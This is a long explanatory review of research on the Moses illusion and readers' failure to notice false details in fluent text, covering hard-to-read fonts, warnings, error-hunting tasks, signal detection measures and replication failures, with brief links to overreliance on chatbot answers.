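# Hard-to-read text, warnings and friction as remedies for missed errors in fluent text

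## Why readers miss errors in fluent text, and how a remedy is judged

A semantic illusion is a reader's failure to notice a false detail in a sentence despite knowing the correct fact. Psychologists also call it the Moses illusion, after the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", though most who do so know that the Ark was Noah's. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tried to prevent such errors with difficult fonts, warnings, error-finding tasks and slower reading. Designers of AI chatbots now face a similar problem, because chatbot answers read smoothly whether or not they are right. They have tried disclaimers, highlighted passages and compulsory pauses.

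### The Moses question

Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published the first experiments in 1981, in *From Words to Meaning*. Participants saw questions one at a time on a computer screen, for five seconds each. Erickson and Mattson had distorted four of the questions by replacing a true detail with a false but related one, such as Noah with Moses, or Jonah with Joshua in a question about what swallowed him. The participants had been warned about such questions. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modelled their instructions on the originals. They gave people a sample trick question (why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign?) and asked them to write "can't say" whenever a question had no correct answer if taken literally. Even so, Erickson and Mattson's participants answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong.

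Some of those people might not have known their Bible. To rule this out, experimenters usually finish with a knowledge check, asking the same thing as an open question ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?") and dropping every trial on which the participant didn't know the answer. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, point out that this check is imperfect because people are tired by then, and having just read about Moses on the Ark makes them worse at naming Noah. The effect on the results seems small. When Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, excluded the trials that failed their check, the illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%.

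In another of the 1981 experiments, Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Adam or Abraham in some versions and with Richard Nixon in another. Nobody accepted Nixon. Later accounts disagree on how often people fell for the other names. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3%, which may be a mistake because it is also the figure for the first experiment. The table in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis on the illusion (Büttner, 2002), gives 35.8% for the ordinary impostors, 33.2% for names chosen for their similar meaning and 13.5% for names chosen for their similar sound. Either way, the illusion needs an impostor that more or less belongs in the same story.

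### Partial matching and the second look

Several simpler explanations have failed. One is that people notice the error about Moses but politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling one group to ignore small inconsistencies and answer the gist, and another to take every question literally. If people were noticing the errors and covering for them, the literal task should have been easier, but it was slower and produced more mistakes. Nearly thirty years later, Speckmann and Unkelbach included "can't say" among the four on-screen answers to every question, so that choosing it was neither rude nor laborious. Their 98 students still picked the Moses answer on almost half of the distorted questions (9.7 out of 20). In further experiments, paying people for correct answers helped a little.

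Readers don't skip the word, either. People still fell for the illusion when Erickson and Mattson had them read the questions aloud. Reder and Kusbit timed reading word by word and found that people spent, if anything, longer on the false name when they missed the error. They also had some participants study the correct facts just before the test. Those participants answered faster and knew more, but according to Büttner's table they still fell for 31% of the distorted questions, compared with 35% without the study session.

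The remaining explanation was what Reder and her colleagues call partial matching. On this account, the words of the question call up a story from memory, here the one about the Ark, and the reader compares the question with it. The reader accepts the match if there is enough overlap, without testing each word against its counterpart. Moses overlaps enough with Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so the reader takes the answer "two" from the story. Nixon has almost nothing in common with Noah, so the overlap is too small.

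Heekyeong Park and Reder later described this as a two-step process. The reader first makes the rough comparison, then inspects the text carefully only if the fit is poor. That inspection may confirm which word is wrong. This is usually a sensible way to read, because people seldom see a fact in the exact words in which they learned it, and a reader who stopped at every slip would get through very little.

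Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that the matching works on single features of meaning rather than whole words. They asked people another question just before the distorted one. When the earlier question was about something that sets Moses apart from Noah ("What sea did Moses part?"), people fell for the illusion 30% of the time. When it was about something the two men share, the rate was 41%, about the same as after an irrelevant question. A remedy that only makes people look harder at the word "Moses" may therefore not help, since they can read it carefully and still accept him as a suitable biblical figure.

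The two-pass account is the best supported, but it is probably too simple. Beucler and colleagues found that some people avoid the illusion without a slow second look, and that people who fall for it are less confident than they are about sound questions.

### Checking without knowing it

That dip in confidence fits with a second line of research, on what psychologists call validation: the routine comparison of incoming text with what the reader already knows and believes, which on this view is simply part of understanding a sentence. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, devised a way of catching it in the act. In their epistemic Stroop task people read short statements word by word, some true and some plainly false, and at the end they have to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. Truth has nothing to do with the job. Yet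 people are slower to answer "yes" to a correctly spelled word when the statement it completes is false, as if the falsehood were pulling them towards "no". (The original Stroop task works in a similar way: people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue.)

So readers register some falsehoods without looking for them, but they often don't become aware of them. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) had people judge whether each sentence of a short story was consistent with what came before. In one contradiction, men who had been playing cards were later playing chess. Over three experiments, participants missed 40% or more of the contradictions. Murray Singer and colleagues, whose method Frick and Schüler borrowed, had earlier found that readers missed nearly half, even though the contradictions in those texts reliably slowed readers down.

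It is still unclear how automatic this checking is. *Validating the truth of propositions* reports recordings of electrical activity in the brain that showed a distinct response to false sentences only in people whose task had put them in an evaluative mindset. Readers' beliefs also matter. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) ran the epistemic Stroop task with claims about disputed questions of science and policy, such as whether biomass can replace fossil fuels. False claims slowed people's responses when they contradicted the reader's view, but people responded to false claims that fit their view about as fast as to true ones. An error that a reader would like to be true may therefore not trigger even a silent check.

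Errors in AI answers tend to resemble the substitution of Moses for Noah. A language model builds its text from likely continuations, so when it gets a detail wrong, it tends to give the right sort of person or date but the wrong particular one, usually in the same assured tone as the surrounding text. It seldom makes an error as obvious as naming Nixon instead of Noah. Chatbot users are also often worse off than participants in a Moses experiment, who by design know the correct fact. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so reading more closely can at best prompt them to look it up.

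### Telling sharper readers from more suspicious ones

If a remedy leads readers to catch more errors, they may have become better at telling false from true, or they may only be calling more things false. To separate the two, an experimenter has to include correct items as well and measure two rates. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of errors that readers notice or correct. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that they reject or doubt.

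Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first worked out for radar operators, turns the pair into two other quantities. It assumes that every sentence gives the reader some inner impression of wrongness, stronger on average for false sentences than for sound ones, and that the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves of equal width. Readers call a sentence false when the impression passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and the criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

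d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reader cannot tell false items from sound ones at all. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to call anything an error, as is usual with Moses questions.

An invented example shows why both are needed. Readers read 100 sentences that each contain a false detail and 100 accurate ones, first without help and then with one of two remedies.

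| Condition | Errors caught | Sound sentences doubted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Remedy A | 70 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 2.28 | 0.61 |
| Remedy B | 70 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 1.30 | 0.12 |

Counting only the errors caught would not distinguish remedy A from remedy B. Remedy A makes readers better at telling false sentences from sound ones and hardly changes their general readiness to object, while remedy B only makes them object more readily. The difference in false alarms grows when errors are rare, as one hopes they are in practice. In 1,000 sentences of which 50 are false, readers under either remedy catch 35 errors, but they also object to 38 sound sentences with remedy A and 209 with remedy B. About six out of seven alarms under remedy B are therefore false, and a reader who notices this will probably start to ignore them.

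Remedy B, which shifts the criterion, may still be well worth having where a missed error could kill a patient and a needless check takes a minute. But it has a different effect from remedy A and is usually easier to achieve, since a sufficiently alarming notice might be enough.

Kamas and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the Moses illusion, printing the critical word of some questions in capitals (MOSES, or NOAH in the undistorted version). Detection rose from 48% to 62%, but "can't say" answers to undistorted questions also rose, from 4% to 9%. Using measures similar to d′ and c that do not assume bell curves, they found a small gain in sensitivity and a clear shift towards calling questions distorted. When their group averages are put into the formulas above, which is rough because it pools all the readers, the gain disappears (d′ is 1.70 without capitals and 1.65 with them)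 and c drops from 0.90 to 0.52. In their replication, which added a knowledge check, d′ does rise, from 1.83 to 1.97. Overall, the capitals seem to have made readers slightly better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones, and considerably more inclined to call any question distorted.

### The same measures for AI advice, and what to measure

Research on AI advice calls the same pair overreliance, which is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. If "detecting" an error means rejecting the wrong answer, the overreliance rate is one minus the detection rate, and the underreliance rate is the false alarm rate. In the example, both remedies cut overreliance from 50% to 30%, but remedy A also lowers underreliance from 10% to 4%, while remedy B raises it to 22%. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can measure only overreliance. Unlike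 with Moses questions, a user who accepts a wrong answer may already have believed it, which makes it unclear whether the AI is to blame. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

Experiments also differ in what they count as falling for an error. Many record whether people notice it immediately, by writing "can't say" or marking the sentence. Others test later for learned errors, which are false details that readers take from a text and then give as answers. In a study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, described by Abendroth and Richter, people answered simple questions such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later they read stories with some of the answers falsified and took the questions again. Some now gave the false answer to questions they had earlier got right. A third group of studies records what people do, such as which car they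 choose, which treatment they recommend, or whether they hand in a report with the mistake still in it.

Whether a reader notices an error does not always affect what they do. One reader may miss a false date and never need it again, and another may doubt an AI answer but send it on anyway because the workday is nearly over. Employers and hospitals care about what readers do, and measuring this also shows a remedy's drawbacks, such as the extra seconds spent on each answer and the number of people who switch the remedy off.

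## The hard-to-read font: an experiment of 2008 and its replications

Song and Schwarz, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, wondered whether people miss the error about Moses partly because the question is so easy to read. If so, a hard-to-read font might be enough to make them notice it. They tested this in two small experiments that also included a question with no error in the same font, so any gain in noticing errors can be compared with any loss in answering ordinary questions correctly.

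### Two questions in two typefaces

Some students read everything in black 12-point Arial, a plain typeface. The others read grey 12-point Brush Script, which imitates brush handwriting. Brush Script was harder to read but still quite legible. On a scale of ease from 1 to 7, five students gave a sample sentence in Arial an average of 6.8, and five others gave the same sentence in Brush Script 4.2.

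In Experiment 1, 32 undergraduates read the instructions with the Gerald Ford example, then answered a question with no error, "Which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks, and pocket knives?", followed by the Moses question. The instructions served as a warning, which is itself a remedy, so any effect of the font was in addition to that warning.

Of the 17 students who read Arial, 15 (88%) answered "two" to the Moses question and one wrote "can't say". Of the 15 who read Brush Script, 8 (53%) answered "two" and 6 (40%) wrote "can't say". On the sound question, about cuckoo clocks, 15 of the 17 Arial readers named Switzerland, but only 8 of the 15 Brush Script readers did. Of the other seven, four named a different country and three wrote "don't know". Nobody in either group wrote "can't say" to this question, so the hard font did not make students mistake a sound question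 for a trick, but some of them gave a wrong answer or none when they would probably have been right in Arial.

Experiment 2 used 60 undergraduates, 30 for each typeface, and replaced the Moses question with one based on a less famous story, in which Joshua takes the place of Jonah. Wrong answers of "whale" or "fish" fell from 14 (47%) in Arial to 7 (23%) in Brush Script. "Can't say" rose from 7 (23%) to 12 (40%), but a gap that wide would turn up about one time in six if the font made no difference. About a third of the students didn't know the story. On the undistorted question, correct answers fell from 19 (63%) to 15 (50%) and "don't know" rose from 6 to 11, but neither change was statistically significant. When Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments, the benefit on the distorted questions and the harm on the undistorted one were both statistically significant.

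### Why an awkward font might help

The explanation starts from the common experience that familiar things are easy to take in. According to Song and Schwarz, people also infer the reverse, so when something is easy to take in they feel that they have met it before, even if the ease comes only from good printing. In a 1999 study by Rolf Reber and Schwarz, people more often judged statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" to be true when the colour of the print stood out well from the background. Other researchers found that people believed the saying "woes unite foes" more readily than the same claim without the rhyme. A familiar claim feels like one that many people hold, and readers don't examine it closely.

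A question in clear type therefore feels familiar, its first answer feels obvious, and the reader gives it. In Brush Script the same question feels slightly strange, and the reader trusts that first answer less. This distrust helps when the first answer is "two" and hurts when it is "Switzerland". On this account, the overlap between Moses and Noah, which the partial matching theory uses to explain the missed error, is only one of several things that make a question easy to process. Poor contrast, a muffled voice or background noise should also help people notice an error.

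A simpler explanation is that hard-to-read type makes people pay more attention, so they catch more errors. Song and Schwarz reject it because extra attention should not make anyone worse at answering the undistorted question, whose answer is Switzerland. This is a good argument if hard-to-read type really does lower accuracy on that question, but only Experiment 1 showed this clearly.

They also predicted when the effect should disappear. Difficulty makes readers doubt their answer only as long as they think it comes from the question. Once something draws their attention to the typeface, they can blame the typeface and stop treating the difficulty as a sign of anything about the content. This is a problem for using a hard font as a permanent safeguard, because someone who reads page after page of grey Brush Script will quickly work out why it is tiring. If the theory is right, the benefit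 should then fade, though the text will still be tiring to read.

### How common errors would have to be

Song and Schwarz did not work out when the benefits of a hard-to-read font would outweigh its drawbacks. The calculations here are an addition to their paper and rest on tiny samples. The shares of correct answers below count "can't say" as correct for a distorted question and "Switzerland" as correct for the sound one.

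| | Arial | Brush Script |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, distorted question | 6% | 40% |
| Experiment 1, sound question | 88% | 53% |
| Experiment 1, average of the two | 47% | 47% |
| Experiment 2, distorted question | 23% | 40% |
| Experiment 2, sound question | 63% | 50% |
| Experiment 2, average of the two | 43% | 45% |

With one faulty question for every sound one, then, the font made almost no difference to overall accuracy. For other mixtures, call the share of faulty items p, the gain on faulty items G and the loss on sound items L. The hard font pays when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which means when

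p > L / (G + L)

In Experiment 1, G was 34.1 percentage points and L was 34.9, so the font is a net benefit only if more than 51% of all items are faulty. In Experiment 2, G was 16.7 and L was 13.3, so the share must exceed 44%.

Text that people read for a purpose is rarely wrong half the time. Suppose that 50 items in 1,000 are faulty. At the rates of Experiment 1, switching to Brush Script would let readers catch 17 more errors but lose 332 right answers. At the rates of Experiment 2, they would catch 8 more errors and lose 127 right answers. The switch would be worthwhile only if each extra error caught were worth between 15 and 20 right answers. That could be true of some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, but a hospital that worried about doses would be unlikely to print them in a hard-to-read typeface.

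These thresholds are fragile. If just two more Brush Script readers in Experiment 1 had named Switzerland, the 51% threshold would have dropped to 39%. People also had to answer the sound question from memory. Someone reading a report doesn't, so the font might do them much less harm, perhaps causing only a few needless doubts. But even if the loss on sound text were a tenth of what it was in Experiment 1, and the whole gain survived, the font would do more good than harm only where more than about 9% of items were wrong. The gain itself has not held up well since.

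### The puzzles that made the idea famous

The idea that hard-to-read type makes people think harder is famous mostly because of an experiment on reasoning. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. As with the Moses question, solvers have to distrust the first answer they think of. Students who read the puzzles in normal type solved 1.90 out of 3 on average, and those who read them in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45.

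Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled Alter's experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them their own. The 7,367 participants solved on average 1.43 puzzles in normal type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.06 fewer to 0.05 more in hard-to-read type. Of the 17 experiments, only Alter's showed a significant gain.

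The whole effect in the 2008 experiment came from one puzzle, about machines making widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard-to-read font solved it, against 4 of the 20 with the normal font. Half of another sample of 300 Princeton students had solved it, so the normal-font group seems to have done unusually badly on that puzzle by chance. If they had done as well as the other Princeton students, the difference would have been far from significant (p = 0.36).

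Alter and two colleagues reasonably replied that the font might help only able people, since nobody can solve a problem that is beyond them by thinking harder. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways. The font did not improve the scores of Yale undergraduates, or of people who did well on an intelligence test or in school mathematics. It also didn't help the 2,145 people who solved all three puzzles once they had learned that the tempting answers were wrong. Before getting those hints, they had solved an average of 2.46 puzzles in normal type and 2.45 in the hard-to-read type.

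The hard font did slow people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but it's not obvious that they spent the extra three seconds thinking. One of the replications, led by Valerie Thompson, found that people were just as confident of their answers in the hard font, and another researcher found no change in the size of their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. The confidence result counts against Song and Schwarz's explanation that the hard font works by making people trust their first answer less. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may use the added time to justify the answer they already have.

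They also point out that when researchers hand out questionnaires in a public place, people can look at the sheet and walk away, and those who walk away from grey italics are probably the least motivated. The people who stay would then do better than the normal-font group even if the font had not improved anyone's performance. In the five experiments run in public, including Alter's, the hard-font group scored slightly higher (2.00 against 1.91), a difference that could easily be chance.

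Hard-to-read fonts have done only a little better on other kinds of problem. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit, whether or not people were good with numbers. Of five attempts to show that hard fonts help people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, one succeeded. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) studied the framing effect, people's tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. They found no reliable effect of the font with 158 people in a laboratory or with 271 online. But in a preregistered study of 732 people, with the plan fixed in advance, the hard font did weaken the framing effect in the best-known scenario, a choice between two programmes against a disease.

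The font may affect judgement in some tasks, but the effects tend to be so small that detecting them takes hundreds or thousands of people. The experiment of 2008, by contrast, found a drop of 35 points with 32 people.

### Repeating the Moses experiment

Meyer and colleagues also put the Moses question to 539 people who were waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston in 2012. Of those who read it in normal type, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% of those who read it in hard-to-read type. The share who answered "zero", which is arguably right, was 17% in normal type and 16% in hard-to-read type. The two groups' answers barely differed in this comparison, which is by far the largest published for the Moses question.

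The Boston study differed from the original in one important way, because nobody had warned its participants about faulty questions. A hard font may help only readers who already know that a question can be a trick and that "can't say" is an acceptable answer. But Swami and four colleagues (2014) describe no warning either, and they found a large effect. They were studying belief in conspiracy theories and used the Moses question only to check that their fonts, again Arial and Brush Script, had made people think more analytically. Of 140 Londoners who filled in a paper survey for £1.50, 12% answered the question correctly in Arial and 35% in Brush Script. The survey had no sound question for comparison, so it cannot show whether the font also did harm.

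Ten years later another group repeated two of Swami's studies, this time as a registered report, in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data. The font study in *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories (2024)* had 488 participants, more than three times the original number. The hard-to-read font did not lead them to think more analytically or weaken their belief in conspiracy theories.

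Two research teams have repeated the 2008 experiment. Janoušková, Kocyan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of font readability on the Moses illusion*, gave 87 undergraduates two questions, one of them distorted. The error was reported by 43% of those who read the hard font and 37% of those who read the easy font. The difference was not significant. If the two font groups were about the same size, the true effect of the hard font could be anywhere from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 27. That range excludes the 34-point gain in "can't say" answers in Experiment 1 but includes the 17-point gain in Experiment 2.

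The other replication is a class project by four students at the University of California, San Diego. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)* (Boskovic, 2024) and *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) are online write-ups of it from December 2024. Both describe the same participants, so they count as one experiment. The students preregistered it and recruited their target of 52 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, so these are final results and not a pilot. Each font had 26 participants. The students used the original questions, warning and fonts, and added a knowledge check, which one participant failed.

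The effect reappeared in this experiment. In Arial, 23 of 25 people (92%) answered "two", compared with 18 of 26 (69%) in Brush Script. Hardly anyone wrote "can't say", but several people objected in their own words, for example that Moses had not built an ark. Counting those objections as well, 4% noticed the error in Arial and 27% in Brush Script. The students calculated a p-value of 0.04 for the drop in "two" answers. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.075, so the result is only suggestive.

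This replication differs from the original on the sound question. Of the people who read it in Arial, 13 of 26 (50%) answered Switzerland, as did 15 of 26 (58%) in Brush Script. If this result holds, the hard font does not reduce accuracy on sound questions, and the break-even arithmetic no longer applies. The reason for preferring the familiarity account to plain extra attention also disappears, because extra attention could not explain the original's loss on the sound question. Boskovic suspects something like extra attention, since Brush Script is so odd a choice for a quiz that participants may have guessed it was the point of the study and spent longer on the question.

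The students' software didn't record which font each participant had seen, so the students asked everyone to type "Arial" or "Brush" in what looked like an attention check. If participants did this before they reached the Moses question, it drew their attention to the font, which according to Song and Schwarz should have weakened the effect.

The table lists the tests that used a distorted question about the Bible, in order of sample size, smallest first. The studies did not all define success the same way, so the gaps between the fonts are easier to compare across studies than the percentages.

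| Study | People | What counts as success | Easy font | Hard font | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 32 | wrote "can't say" | 6% | 40% | 34 |
| Allen and colleagues | 51 | noticed the error in any words | 4% | 27% | 23 |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 60 | wrote "can't say" | 23% | 40% | 17 |
| Janoušková and colleagues | 87 | reported an error | 37% | 43% | 6 |
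| Swami | 140 | answered correctly | 12% | 35% | 23 |
| Meyer and colleagues | 539 | did not answer "two" | 31% | 34% | 3 |

All six differences favour the hard font, which is some evidence that the effect is not zero. Except in Swami's survey, though, the gain shrinks steadily as the samples grow. This would be expected if the real effect is small and small experiments get noticed mainly when chance has exaggerated their results. The pattern is not conclusive, because the three smallest experiments are also the ones known to have included a warning, and a hard font might still help readers who are already watching for errors.

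All of these experiments also gave each person only one distorted question. One answer about Moses is a very coarse measure, and it can't show whether the effect would last beyond the first surprise. Allen and colleagues suggest hiding the distorted question among 20 or 30 others. Testing several hundred people this way, with the original warning, would probably settle whether the font does anything useful.

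### Typos, tired readers and memory fonts

Few experiments have tested how fonts affect people's ability to find errors in anything longer than a question. In *The impact of font on typo detection*, Heffernan, Wolfe and Kosovicheva (2025) had nine people search paragraphs of unrelated words for spelling mistakes. Half the time the text was in Arial, and half the time it was in a narrow typeface with strong contrast between thick and thin strokes. Half of the paragraphs contained a mistake. People took longer with the narrow typeface and were no more accurate overall. They were worst at finding swapped letters, and did worse at this in the narrow typeface than in Arial.

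This is a very small study, and a typo differs from a Moses error because readers can spot it without knowing the subject. Still, the study shows a drawback that the quiz questions were too short to reveal: a typeface that makes letters harder to tell apart also hides some typos. A single wrong digit in a date or a dose is much more like a typo than a Moses error, so such a typeface could hide it too.

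*Demotivated, but still attentive* had people read a 2,780-word German article on evolution, one sentence at a time, in plain Arial, grey italic Comic Sans or a grey copperplate script. People reading the hard type were less motivated, but their minds wandered about as often and they understood the article equally well. The article contained no planted errors, so the study didn't directly test whether hard type helps people detect them. But it suggests that hard type lowers motivation over a few thousand words without improving comprehension, and readers who can choose will presumably read something else.

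Hard-to-read fonts have also been tried as study aids. In 2015 Meyer and colleagues still thought such fonts might help memory even if they didn't help reasoning, because several groups had reported gains and reading words slowly plausibly helps people remember them. The best-known typeface based on this idea is Sans Forgetica, from Melbourne, which has a backward slant and gaps in its letters. Its makers promoted it as a memory aid, but Taylor, Sanson and colleagues found in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* that it did not improve memory. In *Why dysfluent Font does not aid Second Language Learning*, Tsigeman-Gorenko, Likhanov and colleagues (2026) tested 480 students on texts in a foreign language and found that a hard font did not help them remember or understand the texts.

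Even a font that did strengthen memory would be a doubtful remedy for missed errors, because readers would presumably also better remember the false details they had failed to recognize as false. Designers have nonetheless tried distorted type on chatbot answers, though they later dropped it.

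## Trick questions: warning people, setting them to hunt for errors and giving them time

If an awkward typeface does little to make people notice Moses, the obvious alternative is to warn them that some of the questions are wrong. Nearly every experiment on the illusion already does this, and participants typically still miss a third to a half of the errors. A general warning may help very little. In ordinary type, 88% of the students whom Song and Schwarz had warned answered "two", compared with 69% of the people whom Meyer and colleagues asked in Boston without a warning. Students and people waiting for fireworks differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but these figures give no sign that the warning helped.

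### Answering the question or judging it

Reder and Kusbit compared people who answered the gist of a question with people who had to take it literally. According to Büttner's table, those who had to take it literally still accepted 24% to 35% of the faulty questions. The 24% came from people who had studied the correct facts beforehand and then read each question one word at a time.

Asking people to take more care does help. In 1997 van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans had Dutch participants decide whether each question was accurately phrased. Participants missed 18% of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when the instructions gave speed and accuracy equal weight. Some of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to object to any question, which would also reduce the number of missed errors.

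Where the error stands in the sentence also matters. Brédart and Modolo (1988) gave French-speaking participants statements to judge as true or false. Some emphasized the false name ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and others emphasized a true detail ("It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark"). People missed 9% of the errors in the first form and 34% in the second. In a similar experiment a year later, Brédart and Docquier found that underlining the false name and printing it in capitals cut misses from 32% to 14%.

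True details can also make a false one harder to notice. In 1993 Barton and Sanford described an air crash to people and asked where the survivors should be buried. 76% noticed that survivors don't need burying when the description contained nothing relevant to burial, but only 49% noticed when it included relevant details.

Experiments by Brédart and his colleagues seemed to show that readers catch the error once they look at the incorrect word. Kamas and colleagues objected that Brédart and Modolo had not included the matching true statements, such as "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Without these, people might have been rejecting any name that a sentence singled out, correct or not.

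If singling out the name made people no better at telling true from false, it must have made them reject many more true statements. By the formulas for sensitivity and criterion, if they wrongly rejected 5% of the true statements in the ordinary form, they would have had to reject about 23% of those that singled out the name. The capitals that Kamas and colleagues used raised false alarms by five points at most. The gain that Brédart and Modolo found was therefore probably real, though smaller than their figures suggest.

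### Hunting for errors and nothing else

People in these experiments usually have to find the answer and watch for a fault at the same time. Kamas and colleagues thought the answer "two" might come to mind so quickly that people say it before they have finished checking the question. This fits the common experience of answering "two" and realizing a moment later what was wrong with the question. If this account is right, people who don't have to answer should catch far more errors.

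To test this, they gave 26 students the usual task, while another 26 read the same questions but only pressed a button marked "distorted" or "normal". Everyone then took a knowledge check, and the results cover only the facts they knew. The table adds d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion), calculated from the group averages.

| | Answering while watching for faults | Only hunting for faults |
|---|---|---|
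| Faulty questions recognized | 40% | 62% |
| Faulty questions accepted | 37% | 38% |
| "Don't know" or another wrong answer to a faulty question | 23% | not an option |
| Sound questions called faulty | 5% | 11% |
| Average time to recognize a faulty question | 4.4 s | 5.2 s |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The people hunting for errors recognized many more of the faulty questions than the other group did, but they also accepted just as many. Their gain matches the share of answers that the other group had split between "don't know" and wrong guesses. The hunters had only two buttons and couldn't answer "don't know", so many of those who were unsure presumably pressed "distorted". They also raised twice as many false alarms and took about a fifth longer on the faulty questions they recognized.

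After every question the screen showed the correct response, so both groups saw dozens of times how the trick worked, but they still fell for some of the questions. In a paper subtitled "Response bias not sensitivity", Kamas and colleagues concluded that people can't switch to checking a question word by word, even when they try, and can only become more willing to call it faulty.

An earlier experiment in the same paper had results in the same direction. Students first studied the true facts, with the name in capitals for some ("NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark"), the answer in capitals for others ("TWO"), and no capitals for the rest. They later missed 24% of the errors if they had studied the name in capitals, 33% if the answer was in capitals and 29% if there were no capitals. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the three versions (d′ was 3.11, 2.88 and 3.09).

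The subtitle overstates the case a little. With groups of 26, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in sensitivity, and the people hunting for errors did score slightly higher. Capitals in the question itself produced a small gain in sensitivity. So did the earlier question about what sets Moses apart from Noah ("What sea did Moses part?"), which was the only one of the paper's methods that improved sensitivity without also making people readier to object. It can't serve as a remedy, though, because whoever writes the reminder must already know that Moses is the wrong name and Noah the right one, and could simply correct the text.

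Being readier to object also has some value. About half the questions in the test were faulty, and people doing the usual task were far too trusting. If every response other than "can't say" counts as accepting the question, they classified about 68% of the questions correctly, while people hunting for errors classified about 76% correctly. The trade-off is worse when errors are rare. Out of 1,000 questions of which 50 are faulty, the hunters would catch 11 more errors than people doing the usual task but raise about 57 more false alarms.

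### How often errors occur

People would probably be less ready to object if only one question in 20 were faulty. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how common the faulty questions were. Participants missed many of the errors, but they caught a larger share when faulty questions were more common.

This matters for every figure in this line of research, because experimenters usually make half of the questions faulty. Readers of an encyclopedia or a competent report meet errors much less often, and on this evidence they should miss a larger share of them. It also suggests that as a source improves and its errors become rarer, readers become less likely to catch those that remain.

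Bottoms and colleagues also found that participants who had overlooked a false detail were more likely to give it later as the answer to a general knowledge question, even if they had known the right answer beforehand. Kamas and colleagues had seen the same effect in an unpublished experiment. They asked people questions such as "Who took the animals on the Ark?" after some had read the question about Moses, some the question about Noah, and some a version that named nobody. People gave the false name 13.8% of the time if they had read it earlier, 2.7% if they had read the true name and 3.3% if they had read neither. For the half of the questions that fooled people most often, the figures were 21.5%, 5.0% and 4.6%.

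The effect also distorts the research. Researchers usually discard the trials of people who answer "Moses" in the knowledge check, which removes some of those on whom the illusion worked best. Bottoms and colleagues argue that this analysis therefore underestimates the illusion.

*Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* (Hsu and Kaiser, 2025) reports three studies in which adding another mistake, such as a misspelling or a missing word, to sentences with a false detail seemed to distract people from that detail. The studies tested whether such mistakes put readers on guard, as errors of the same kind may do, since a typo could be a sign that the writer was careless and that the facts need checking. There was no clear sign that noticing the added mistake made people read more deeply.

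Both findings would make sense if people learn what to look for. Someone who has just been fooled by a false name looks out for the next one, whereas someone who has found a typo may feel that finding it was enough. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that writers should not leave small mistakes in a text to keep readers alert.

### Paying for correct answers

People might catch the errors if they cared enough. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with a total of 613 participants on a German university campus, using 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. All participants received a flat €4. One group got nothing more, another won 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one, and a third won or lost 30 cents per question and could earn up to €12 extra. Participants neither won nor lost money for answering "don't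 know".

People fell for 8.9 of the 20 faulty questions with no stakes, 8.2 with 15 cents at stake and 7.8 with 30 cents. The trend was statistically significant when the researchers combined the experiments, but not in the second experiment alone. They calculated that they had paid about €4 for each illusion avoided.

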